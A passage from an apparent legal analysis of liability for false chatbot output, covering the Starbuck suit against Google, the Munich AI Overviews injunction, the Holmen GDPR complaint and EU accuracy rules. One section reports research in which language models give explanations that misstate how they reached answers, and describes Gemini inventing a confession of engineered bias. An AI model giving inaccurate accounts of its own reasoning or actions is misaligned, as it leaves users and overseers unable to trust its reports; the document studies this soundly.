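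### Harm without a lost contract

Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, applied and required him to allege actual harm. Adams didn't need to choose between Tennessee and Delaware law, because Delaware presumes harm from certain kinds of accusation and Tennessee accepts emotional distress as harm. Starbuck had alleged that he feared attacks on himself and his family by people who believed the answers.

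Proving how much of this fear Google caused will be difficult. The complaint itself states that Starbuck faces serious threats because of his activism "even without Google's defamation".

### Why a chatbot is a poor witness about itself

Before the ruling, Volokh had called the chatbot's supposed admissions "red herrings" in The Volokh Conspiracy. He doubted that an AI system's statements about facts or law were even evidence of them, let alone admissions by Google. Adams was answering a narrower question, whether to disregard an allegation before discovery, the stage when each side can demand documents and question witnesses. Still, Volokh has the better view of the chatbot statements' value as evidence.

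The complaint itself gives good reasons to doubt a chatbot's confessions, which can be as inaccurate as its accusations. In 2023 Bard stated that Google had apologised to Starbuck, which he says never happened. In August 2025 Gemma withdrew an accusation as fabricated, but then falsely described the invented women's allegations as complaints about workplace mistreatment.

Courts sometimes give extra weight to a statement that harms the speaker's own interests, because people rarely make such statements falsely. That reasoning does not apply to Gemini, because its answer could not harm it. The Chinese chatbot that invented a university campus likewise suggested that its user sue.

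A language model does not normally have access to the kind of information Gemini reported, which was how many people had received false answers about Starbuck. Its parameters do not store a record of other people's conversations, and answering one user does not update a count that it can read when answering the next. Gemini could have looked up the number only if Google had connected it to the company's usage records, and even then someone or something would have had to work out which answers were false. A model can generate a precise number as easily as a round one, so the precision of the seven-digit figure does not show that Gemini looked it up.

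Research has found that models also misdescribe how they reach their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

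Models may, however, have limited access to their own internal activity. Later in 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic artificially activated particular concepts inside models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, identified the concept about 20% of the time. But a model couldn't learn from this access what Google's executives intended or how many users had read an answer.

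A simple test could show how much Gemini's statement is worth. Let $E$ mean that Google engineered a bias against Starbuck, and let $C$ mean that Gemini states that it did. The statement multiplies the odds of $E$ by

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(C \mid \text{not } E)} .$$

Suppose testers ask Gemini the same questions about Dora Pellwick, whom nobody at Google has heard of, and it describes a plot against her in 50 of 100 conversations. The denominator is then about 0.5, and since the numerator can't exceed 1, the statement can at most double the odds. Odds of 1 to 1,000 would rise to at most 1 to 500. The statement would deserve more attention if Gemini produced it about Starbuck and never about comparable people, though news coverage of his complaints could also explain the difference.

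### What discovery could show

The conversation logs should show whether leading questions came before the accusations and Gemini's description of an engineered bias. They should also show roughly how many users received answers about Starbuck. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) had raised the question of prompts as evidence in the Meta case. However, Google may have deleted some logs, and it would have none for conversations with copies of Gemma that users downloaded and ran elsewhere.

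Experts could also ask the same versions of the models leading and neutral questions and compare the answers. If a neutral question such as "Who is Robby Starbuck?" regularly produced the accusations, the claim that he induced them would be much weaker.

To test for political bias, the experts would need to ask identical questions about many conservatives and progressives of similar prominence. The complaint offers only one comparison. Bard wrote arguments in 2023 for executing Starbuck but refused a similar request about the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. That is more informative than Gemini's description of itself, but the complaint doesn't quote the prompt about Starbuck, so a difference in wording may explain the different responses.

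Even if a model consistently treated conservatives and progressives differently, that would not prove that anyone intended it, because a model can pick up a bias from its training text. Meta's chatbot had also said Starbuck was at the Capitol riot, which suggests that the error may come from something the two companies' models share, such as text that associates conservative activists with that day. Proving intent would require records of people's decisions, in training instructions, rules for rewarding answers, or internal messages about Starbuck. It would also be odd for Google to secretly build a system to defame its critics without preventing it from revealing the plan to one of them.

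Starbuck doesn't need to prove a plot to win. Volokh argues that ignored notices may be enough. The most useful records may therefore be the notice letters and whatever Google's staff wrote after reading them. If they show that someone with authority over the models recognised a specific accusation as false and chose to do nothing, Starbuck could prove actual malice even though the first false answer was an accident.

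## The Munich injunction against Google's AI Overviews

Robby Starbuck has to prove what people at Google knew, but in Germany the target of a false statement can ask a court to forbid it without proving that anyone knew it was false or was careless. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich applied that rule to accusations in Google's AI Overviews against two publishing companies.

### The warning letter and Google's response

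One of the companies is a publishing house with 12 imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The other is its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), searches on 20 and 26 January for the shop's name and "Betrugsmasche" (scam) produced Overviews that began with "yes". One described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. Both listed features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do about it.

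The Overviews had mixed in facts about other companies. The first source each one listed was a law firm's article that warned about another business and mentioned neither publisher. The publishers filed a sworn statement that they had no connection with the companies named in the Overviews, and Google offered nothing specific to rebut it. Google's system probably made a similar mistake about James Keene when it attributed another man's life sentence to him.

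Google's own autocomplete suggested "scam" to people who typed the shop's name, so a search that included the word may not have been the user's own leading question. In a 2025 copyright ruling, a Munich court accepted that control over an output can pass to a user who provokes it, but not when the prompt is simple (Gesetze Bayern, 2025).

On 2 February the publishers' lawyer wrote to Google, demanding a signed promise to stop and to pay a penalty for any breach. Google replied to an emailed copy the same day, saying it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointing to an online form. The publishers complained again through the form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

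### What the court ordered

The court forbade eight statements about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and its managers could face detention. Google must also pay 80% of the court costs, and each publisher pays 10%. Other EU countries have to recognise the order, so it isn't limited to Germany.

The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. The first concerned the statement that they worked with a debt collector. The court did not consider this damaging enough, so the publishers had to prove it was false, and they hadn't. The second concerned a claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, but neither Overview contained it.

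The preliminary injunction forbids particular statements, but it awards no damages and doesn't establish that Google was careless. German law generally requires intent or negligence for damages, but not for an order to stop. Dora Pellwick could therefore obtain an order against the sentence about prison even if she had lost no clients, but to recover lost fees she would have to prove intent or negligence.

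### Search results and a provider's own statements

German law distinguishes between a direct interferer, who causes harm, and an indirect interferer, who contributes to harm that someone else causes. A search engine that lists links is normally an indirect interferer. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, reasoned in 2018 that people can't make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a search company has no contact with the authors of the pages it lists. The company therefore doesn't have to check those pages in advance, and has to act only after specific notice of an obvious violation.

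Google argued that an Overview is also just a display of other people's information, and that the publishers' complaints had not revealed an obvious violation. The Munich court rejected the comparison with search results for several reasons:

- The Overviews answered the question in new words and arranged the material under headings that the linked pages did not use.
- They contained claims that appeared in none of those pages, including the connection with the other companies.
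- Google introduced the system and is the only one with influence over its algorithms.
- Google can compare an Overview with its sources without contacting their authors.
- People can use the internet without Overviews, because ordinary links already help them find their way around it.

The court also saw a gap in protection. The publishers couldn't sue the writers of the linked pages, who had never accused them of anything. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be answerable for a false accusation that took some investigation to disprove.

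Google also relied on a 2013 ruling about autocomplete, in which the Federal Court of Justice held that a search company had to act only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich judges replied that an Overview answers a question rather than suggesting one, as autocomplete does.

The best of these reasons is that none of the sources contained the accusation. New wording is weaker evidence, because an accurate paraphrase still passes on someone else's claim. The law firm Grünecker points out in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that search engines have long ranked and organised information automatically. The fact that a feature is dispensable also doesn't show that its content belongs to the company offering it. But if no page contains the accusation, there is no other author to hold responsible. A similar argument applies to Section 230 in the United States.

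### Claims taken from customer reviews

That reasoning does not cover everything the court prohibited. Google submitted online reviews in which customers complained about undelivered subscriptions and unjustified payment demands, so some of the prohibited statements, such as the claim that the publishers didn't unlock digital content after payment, may have come from real complaints.

The court held that Google had made these claims its own by reformulating them. Because the claims were damaging, Google had to show that they were true, and reviews by unknown customers weren't enough. The ruling therefore covers unverified claims that an Overview presents as established, as well as invented facts. This is reasonable, because "a customer says he couldn't reach them" and "they can't be reached" are different claims. An Overview that attributed the complaints to reviewers would have been easier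 to defend, although German law can also forbid spreading someone else's false accusation.

The court classed the general accusation of dubious practices as an opinion. German law protects even unreasonable opinions, but this one rested on the false connection with other companies. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. In American defamation cases, by contrast, the absence of a human author helps the company because it makes fault harder to prove.

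### Why the protection for hosts did not apply

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores information supplied by its users is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided that it acts promptly once it finds out. A web forum can rely on this protection when a member posts a false accusation. The Munich court held that Google could not rely on it, because Google had generated the disputed text instead of merely storing it.

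The court added that Article 6(4) lets national courts order a host to end a violation. Google could therefore have faced an injunction even if the court had classified it as a host. The classification still matters under German law, because an intermediary can argue that the notice it received did not make the violation clear enough.

The EU's AI Act helped neither side much. The court found that the act allowed the publishers at most to complain to a market regulator and left their rights under German law intact, but it did use the act's definition of a provider to support its view that Google was responsible for the output.

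### The links and the comparison with press teasers

Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI and can check the links. The court answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it.

The court compared Overviews with newspaper headlines and online teasers, the short texts that invite people to open an article. German courts recognise that some people read only the front page. If a headline makes a complete statement, the publisher is liable for it even when the article corrects it. For example, the headline "Pellwick jailed for fraud" would be unlawful even if the article explained that the prisoner was a different Pellwick. The court held that an Overview also makes a complete statement, and found nothing in the text suggesting it might be unreliable. It added that the feature would lose much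 of its value if users had to check every link.

If anything, the comparison is too favorable to Google. A person who opens the newspaper finds the correction, but the law firm's article did not mention the publishers, so a user who opened it might have assumed that another source supported the accusation. The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* cites studies in which barely 1% of users clicked any source in an Overview.

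The disputed texts appeared under the heading "Overview with AI", and a menu beside them led to further explanations. A prominent warning next to the accusation would have given Google a better argument about how readers understood it, but the accusation would still have been false.

### Other German rulings

German courts have considered false or disputed AI output under several laws.

| Court and date | Dispute | Result |
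|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | Doctors' competition claim over a medical AI Overview | Claim failed, but liability possible in principle |
| Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | Personality rights claim over a false statement by Grok | Order against xAI |
| Hamm, 12 May 2026 | Unfair competition claim over AI output | Provider responsible; further appeal allowed |
| Munich, 28 May 2026 | Company personality rights claim over AI Overviews | Most of the requested injunction granted |
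| Berlin, 1 June 2026 | Trade mark and unfair competition claims over AI search results | Claims failed |

The Frankfurt case, often described as a surgeon's lawsuit, concerned an Overview about penis enlargement. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that a group of doctors brought it. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit* reports that the judges accepted that an objectively incorrect Overview could unlawfully obstruct competitors, particularly on a medical subject, but found that this one was not false when read in full. Because the doctors lost on the facts, the decision is compatible with the Munich ruling.

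The Hamburg order concerned Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had falsely stated on X that the campaign group Campact received tax money. Grok posts there under its own name, so attributing its statement to xAI was easier than attributing to Google a summary surrounded by links.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich decisions as converging on the same result. The Berlin decision fits this view less well. In a case about perfumes sold as imitations of famous brands, the Berlin court held that users understand AI search results as summaries of other people's websites, whereas the Munich court assumed less cautious users.

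Both rulings can still be right, because a company can be responsible for a sentence without using the brand named in it to sell perfume. The Berlin court had to decide whether the AI results were the search company's own commercial communication, while the Munich court had to decide who was responsible for a false accusation.

### The appeal

Google said in June that it would appeal. It told Reuters that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way Overviews display web content (quoted in So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). No appeal decision had been publicly reported by early December.

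The appeal would go to Munich's higher regional court. The Federal Court of Justice does not hear appeals over preliminary injunctions, so its first ruling on AI output may come in the Hamm case, which concerns a different law. Until a higher court rules, other regional courts are free to disagree with the Munich decision.

### Accuracy, usefulness and the cost of checking

After the ruling, Google publicly defended Overviews by saying that the overwhelming majority are accurate. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports an analysis by the start-up Oumi for the New York Times, which found that Overviews based on Gemini 3, no longer Google's newest model, were right 91% of the time. Even a much higher average would not have changed the ruling, because the court was judging particular sentences about two companies rather than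 the overall accuracy of Overviews.

Google can fairly object that the court gave little weight to the time summaries save people. The judges accepted that many users find Overviews helpful, but replied that ordinary search works without them. That explains why Google doesn't deserve the special protection for search engines, though it doesn't show that a rule that made Overviews rarer would be good for the public. Grünecker warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own could lead companies to suppress too much.

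Google's most serious argument is the burden of checking. It told the court that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but the judges found that it had offered no evidence for this. They thought Google could at least compare an Overview with its sources. In Oumi's figures, 91% of answers were correct, but the linked pages failed to support 56% of those correct answers, or about 51% of all answers. A filter that withheld every unsupported answer might therefore remove roughly half of all Overviews even though they were true. Google would need to improve its citations before it could use such a filter.

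The court did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only with a notice, because the publishers had already complained twice. Checking only after a complaint would cost Google far less. The court did refuse to limit the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker suggests that this may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement an Overview is. A duty that began with a notice would resemble the rule that China's Supreme People's Court adopted and the one that Volokh proposes for the United States, except that a German claimant could get an injunction without proving fault.

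### Can Google stop a statement from coming back?

Google told the court that it had already solved the problem, because revisions through machine learning had removed the disputed text. Newer Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had not signed the promise the publishers demanded and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the accusations again.

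The wording of an Overview can change with each search. German courts usually extend an injunction to statements with the same essential content, so a paraphrase can also violate it. Even a filter that recognises paraphrases would miss some. If one Overview in 10,000 still repeated an accusation and people searched for the publisher 5,000 times in a year, the chance of at least one violation would be about 39%.

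A search company can take the safer option of showing no Overview when someone searches for the publishers, leaving the ordinary links in place. Users would lose little. But a general search about subscription scams could still produce an Overview that names the publishers, so Google would also have to check Overviews for those names before displaying them. A chatbot provider has a harder choice, because refusing to discuss a company leaves the user with no answer.

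An occasional failure would not automatically lead to a fine. A German court can issue an injunction without finding fault, but it can punish a violation only if the defendant was at fault. Google could defend itself by showing that it had blocked Overviews for the publishers' names, tested other searches and acted quickly on new complaints. Its defence would be much weaker if it had only waited for the next version of its model to produce different results.

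## Accuracy duties in European law: the Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" and received the false answer that he had murdered two of his children. He may be the only person who received that answer. An American defamation claim would probably fail, because the plaintiff must show that someone else received the statement. European data protection law has no such requirement, so Holmen's complaint tests whether a false answer about a person can be unlawful simply because it is inaccurate.

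### The answer and the complaint

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb (2025) filed the complaint on 20 March 2025. ChatGPT's answer stated that Holmen was serving 21 years for murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and trying to murder the third. It said the two boys had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, but he does have three sons and his home town is Trondheim. noyb says the age gap between the boys in the story is also close to the real one.

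The true details make the story more believable and rule out the excuse that it concerned another man of the same name. They reveal less about what the model had learned about him, because a three-year age gap between brothers is common and the model could have produced it by chance.

Holmen's question was neutral, which suggests an accidental hallucination. The Decoder could not get ChatGPT or four other chatbots to repeat the claims, and noted that earlier prompts might have influenced the answer. According to noyb, ChatGPT's memory of previous chats was off and other accounts could produce the same answer, but the group had not shared evidence of this. The Decoder's failed attempts are weak evidence against Holmen's account, because OpenAI had since changed ChatGPT to search the web when someone asks about a person.

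Three rules in the GDPR bear on such an answer. Norway applies this EU law although it is not a member.

- Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, requires personal data to be accurate. A company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that are inaccurate for the purposes for which it uses them.
- Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.
- Article 17 gives them a right to erasure on certain grounds, such as unlawful use of the data, with exceptions that include freedom of expression.

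The complaint relies only on the first. It asks Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, to order OpenAI to delete the answer and adjust the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also asks for a temporary limit on OpenAI's use of his data and suggests a fine.

In the complaint, noyb argues that OpenAI broke the law because the answer was false and OpenAI should have taken every reasonable step to prevent this. But a company can take every reasonable precaution and still produce a false sentence, so noyb would also have to name a precaution that OpenAI neglected, such as training the model to abstain from questions about people on whom it has little information. The complaint has better evidence in OpenAI's template reply to Holmen when he wrote about the falsehood. A company that knows about a specific error and sends a standard letter will find it hard to show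 that it took every reasonable step.

The accuracy principle falls between the two kinds of liability. Holmen doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew the story was false, or that he lost anything. But because of the word "reasonable", a court would still have to examine much of what it would under a fault standard about how careful OpenAI was.

### Correcting a database and correcting a model

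Suppose a credit agency's database wrongly lists a fraud conviction for Dora Pellwick. A clerk can delete the conviction from her entry, and every later search will return the corrected version. If a language model makes the same false claim, there is no entry to correct. Each of its parameters affects answers on many subjects, and the conviction may not have existed in any form until the model generated the claim. Deleting the training documents that mention Pellwick might even make the problem worse, because models are most likely to fabricate answers about facts that rarely appear in their training data.

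In 2023, OpenAI told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, how it handles inaccurate personal information. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the company corrects inaccuracies where it can, for example by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on selected examples. If that isn't enough, it keeps the personal information out of the output. OpenAI also said it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people who aren't public figures. If that training was in place when Holmen asked about himself, it didn't make the model refuse.

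Regulators disagree about whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in July 2024 that it does not, because training turns text into numerical relationships between tokens that no longer refer to particular people, as *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* (Christakis, 2024) explains. On this view, people can demand that a company correct or erase the whole system's inputs and outputs, but not that it correct the model itself.

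Critics reply that if a chatbot can state Donald Trump's date of birth, the date must be in the model somewhere. This argument is persuasive for facts the model has memorised, but much less so for the pond in Trondheim, which the model could have generated from patterns in other crime reports. In its Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, called for a case-by-case assessment of whether a model is anonymous.

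Holmen can win without settling this dispute, since a sentence that names him is personal data even if the model that produced it contains none. But the dispute affects what OpenAI would have to do if he wins. A filter that reliably hides the falsehood from users may be a complete remedy if the model generates it anew each time, but would leave inaccurate data in place if the model stores it.

### What blocking and web search can cure

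In April 2024 noyb had filed a complaint over a wrong date of birth for a public figure, whom Christakis presumes to be its founder, Max Schrems. OpenAI replied that it could prevent the error only by blocking all information about him, which would interfere with the public's right to be informed. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb objects that blocking only hides the falsehood, and that the GDPR covers data a company uses internally as well as data it shares.

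Blocking suits Holmen better than Schrems. The public has little need for a chatbot's account of a private person, so OpenAI could withhold everything about Holmen with almost no harm to anyone else. But a block on his name might not catch a misspelling, or a question that doesn't name him, such as "Who was convicted of murdering his sons in Trondheim?"

Christakis discusses a more general filter that Google has described. A classifier estimates whether a question names a person and whether that person is a public figure, and the system can decline to answer if the person isn't one. Such a filter could have protected Holmen before he knew he needed it. Pellwick's case is harder because she isn't famous but offers her services to the public. If the chatbot refused to discuss her, a prospective client couldn't learn from it that she is an accountant.

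noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT stopped describing Holmen as a murderer once it could search the web. Search gives the model sources to work from but doesn't change its parameters, so the old error could return if search is unavailable or finds nothing. Search can also introduce new errors, as when Google's Overviews attributed other companies' conduct to the Munich publishers.

OpenAI can easily meet one part of Holmen's request by deleting the original conversation, which is ordinary stored text and still existed when noyb filed the complaint. noyb also worries that OpenAI may use ChatGPT conversations for training, so a false answer could become part of a later model. Excluding the conversation from future training is simpler than removing its influence from a model already trained on it. According to noyb, nobody can be sure of complete erasure without retraining the entire model.

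A sensible order would therefore specify a result that Datatilsynet or another authority could test. It would require OpenAI to delete the conversation, then show that a large set of differently worded questions no longer produced the accusation, both with search on and with it off. An order to make the model accurate about Holmen would be harder to carry out, because nobody could list every statement it might make about him.

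### A complaint that moved to Ireland

No authority has decided the case. In late November 2026, 20 months after filing, noyb's case page still listed it as pending. The page's last entry, dated 30 June 2025, records that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had become the lead authority.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, if a company's use of data affects people in several countries, the authority in the country of its main or only European establishment leads the case. OpenAI has its European office in Dublin. noyb anticipated that the case could move to Ireland and argued that Datatilsynet should keep it, because the people who controlled the model were in the United States. It found only 22 employees of the Dublin office on LinkedIn, most of them in sales and customer service, and called the office "pro forma".

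The earlier complaint about the date of birth also went from a national authority to the DPC. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that the case wasn't Austria's alone to handle, and that the DPC passed it to a complaint-handling unit the following January. According to noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, it was also still pending in autumn 2026. Having a single lead authority saves a company from contradictory orders, but it has also let an office in another country control the pace of Holmen's case.

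### Italy's annulled fine

Italy's authority, the Garante, acted much faster at first. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug exposed some users' data, it temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT's answers didn't always match the facts. The Garante suspended the ban in April on nine conditions. Under one of them, OpenAI had to let people have inaccurate data about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible.

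In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, includes inaccuracy in an opening list of the violations, but the Garante did not fine OpenAI for it. The fine covered five other matters:

- OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the data breach.
- It had not identified a legal basis for training on personal data before it started.
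- Its privacy information was inadequate.
- It did not check users' ages.
- It had not carried out the public information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

The Garante treated the accuracy charge separately because it considered the violation ongoing. OpenAI's Irish office had become the company's recognised European establishment on 15 February 2024, so the Garante sent that charge to the DPC. It kept the five matters it regarded as completed before that date.

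On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. Judge Damiana Colla held that the Garante had opened the case lawfully in January 2024 but should have transferred all of it once the Irish office gained recognition, because no authority had yet made a final decision. She relied on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion, which isn't binding but guides courts. The Garante argued that the opinion applied only to continuing violations, but the judge pointed out that its stated subject is "mainly" such violations, which leaves room for others. She added that the Garante's approach would force a court to examine the substance of each violation before deciding who had the power to act.

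The court didn't consider OpenAI's other objections, so the ruling does not clear the company of the five violations. It also does not settle any question about accuracy, which was never part of the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary written the day after the ruling, describes the fine as the only final GDPR enforcement decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch period and notes that the Garante might still appeal.

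The commentary also points out that the temporary ban led OpenAI, within weeks, to publish a privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and introduce age checks. Pressure from regulators can therefore change a product even if no fine survives in court. But it does not settle what "every reasonable step" means, and Holmen's complaint depends on that question.

### How accurate does a chatbot have to be?

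Regulators have issued guidance while the complaints are pending. A task force of the European Data Protection Board reported in May 2024. According to the Garante's summary of its view, OpenAI processes data to train a model, not necessarily to supply accurate information, but users are likely to take the answers as accurate. The company should therefore explain how the system produces text and how unreliable it can be. This helps to satisfy the GDPR's transparency principle, but the company must still comply with the accuracy principle.

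OpenAI had told the Garante that it never presented ChatGPT as an accurate source and that no language model can be 100% accurate. It also cited a November 2023 study in which its models had the lowest hallucination rate among the main services. These points would not fully answer Holmen's complaint, which was about one particular falsehood.

In provisional guidance from April 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office said that how accurate a system must be depends on its purpose. A tool that helps game designers invent storylines may associate real people with fictional events, but a tool that summarises customers' complaints has to be accurate. Christakis supports this approach and warns that fines for every inaccuracy, including harmless ones, could limit the use of AI in Europe.

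Purpose is a useful test for specialised tools, but it works less well for a general chatbot, which one person uses to write a thriller and another to look up a neighbour. A provider could also try to lower its duty of accuracy by declaring that its product merely generates plausible text. The task force's attention to how users understand the answers is a good defence against that, because when someone asks who a person is, the purpose of the answer is to inform, regardless of the terms of service.

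*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) reports that Sweden's authority recommends retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review. If authorities began to expect such measures as a minimum, a claimant like Holmen could point to any that the provider had not adopted.

### What the AI Act requires

The GDPR protects only people, and only against inaccurate data about them, so it doesn't help a student who gets a wrong date for a battle. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI systems more broadly, but its strictest accuracy rules apply only to a limited group of "high-risk" systems.

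Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life, but the act sets no maximum error rate. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the accuracy level and how it was measured. This resembles the disclosure that Texas required from Pieces Technologies, except that the provider must publish a figure even if it never advertised one.

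A system's intended use largely determines whether it is high-risk. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and helping courts research facts and law. A research tool made for judges is therefore high-risk, while a similar tool for lawyers generally isn't, although far more invented cases have come from lawyers than from judges.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The table lists the dates as they stand after that agreement.

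| What the rules cover | Main duties relevant to false output | Date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | Appropriate accuracy, with the level stated in the instructions | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as many medical devices | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Chatbots and other generative systems | Tell people that they are dealing with AI; mark generated content in a machine-readable way | 2 August 2026; for marking by systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
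| General-purpose models | Document the model; tell businesses that build on it what it can and can't do | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market then, 2 August 2027 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Also test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | As for general-purpose models |

A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks. The most powerful ones count as posing systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on these models in August 2026.

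None of these duties forbids the answer Holmen received. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone asks it about a person. Under the transparency rules, Holmen would have been informed that he was talking to a machine, which he already knew. A machine-readable label would have shown that the story was generated, but not that it was false. A business can learn from the documentation that a model can hallucinate, but this doesn't prevent hallucinations. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, lists four systemic risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A single false story about a murder doesn't fit any of them.

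Other EU laws don't fill this gap. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover damage to reputation. The Digital Services Act mainly concerns illegal content, but false statements are often legal. European law regulates false output based on whom it harms, how the system is used or how much care the provider took, and has no general ban on untrue statements.

### The case for a duty to tell the truth

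Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, researchers at Oxford, think this is a mistake. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), they describe a harm they call "careless speech", in which language models produce plausible, helpful and confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references and biased information. Unlike disinformation, careless speech does not require intent. Each error may be too small to notice, but the paper argues that together they threaten science, education and the shared facts of a democratic society.

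Wachter and colleagues find only limited duties of truth in EU law, most of which apply only to particular sectors. They propose requiring providers to reduce careless speech and to align their models with truth through open, democratic processes. Their precedents are the duties of academics, teachers, archives and libraries, and the German ruling that made Google responsible for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

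The best argument for the proposal is that existing laws require a victim. Holmen can complain because the story was about him. If a chatbot slightly misdescribes a historical event to a million pupils, nobody is in Holmen's position, and no pupil has lost enough to sue. A duty that a regulator enforces could cover that harm. But gradual damage to public knowledge is difficult to measure. Better models might also correct more false beliefs than they create, so a regulator would have to compare what people learn from chatbots with what they would otherwise have read.

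One free speech objection is that a state that can punish untrue answers has to decide what is true, and could use that power against answers it dislikes. The danger is greatest for contested history, politics and new science. In the United States, a law against untrue answers would also face the First Amendment. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to exclude false statements in general from First Amendment protection.

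Wachter and colleagues' emphasis on open processes is a partial reply, because it keeps the decision away from a single ministry or company. A better reply would be a narrower duty that regulates how a provider designs and tests its system, without letting an official rule on individual answers. A regulator could ask whether the provider rewarded guessing in training, or whether the system cites pages that don't support its claims. It could answer both questions without an official version of history. European human rights law also allows proportionate limits on expression to protect other people's rights, so a design duty would have a better chance in a European court than in an American one. It would still affect speech, since a company afraid of a fine might make its chatbot refuse controversial questions.

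The other main objection is that no provider can build a useful general chatbot that is always right. This would defeat a duty to be right every time, but Wachter and colleagues want providers to aim at truth, and a regulator can test whether they do. For example, the regulator could ask a chatbot about 10,000 private people with no criminal record and count the false accusations. If there were three, it could ask the provider what it had done to prevent them and what further measures would cost.

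The test would also show the limits of a duty to aim at truth. If a model made three false accusations per 10,000 questions and answered 100 million questions a year, it would make 30,000 false accusations a year. A provider could take every reasonable measure and still harm thousands of people. Such a duty therefore cannot replace Holmen's right to have a particular falsehood corrected.

### The accuracy paradox

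Li and colleagues, by contrast, worry that regulators and companies already concentrate too much on accuracy. Their "accuracy paradox" is that efforts to make a system more accurate can increase harm, because people trust it more and check it less. They don't oppose better accuracy, but they want the law to protect users' judgement as well.

A simple calculation shows when this could happen. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong and $c$ the share that users check. If users check answers at random and every check reveals an error, the share of answers that mislead someone is

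$$e(1-c).$$

Suppose a chatbot gets 100 of every 1,000 answers wrong, and users check 90% of the answers, so they miss 10 errors. A new version gets only 20 wrong, but users check just 30% of its answers and miss 14 errors. The new version misleads more people although it makes a fifth as many errors. If users had checked at least half of its answers, they would have missed no more errors than before.

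The paradox is therefore possible, but it depends on a large fall in checking. People who rarely checked the old version can't check much less, so a more accurate system is better for them. De Chiara and colleagues' economic model gives a similar result for experts, who may stop checking while checks are still worthwhile. Both arguments are theoretical, so it is important to measure how much users check in practice. The paradox also gives critics a reason to doubt the UK regulator's suggestion that providers publish their statistical accuracy. A reader who sees a figure of 98% could stop checking, even though the figure doesn't show whether the answer on the screen is correct.

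Li and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on checking. An accurate answer can still mislead, for instance by omitting a serious disagreement among experts. They classify such answers as hallucinations, together with flattery and oversimplification. The harm is real, but the label is too broad for legal purposes, because a court can determine whether Holmen killed anyone far more easily than whether a summary of economic policy was too simple.

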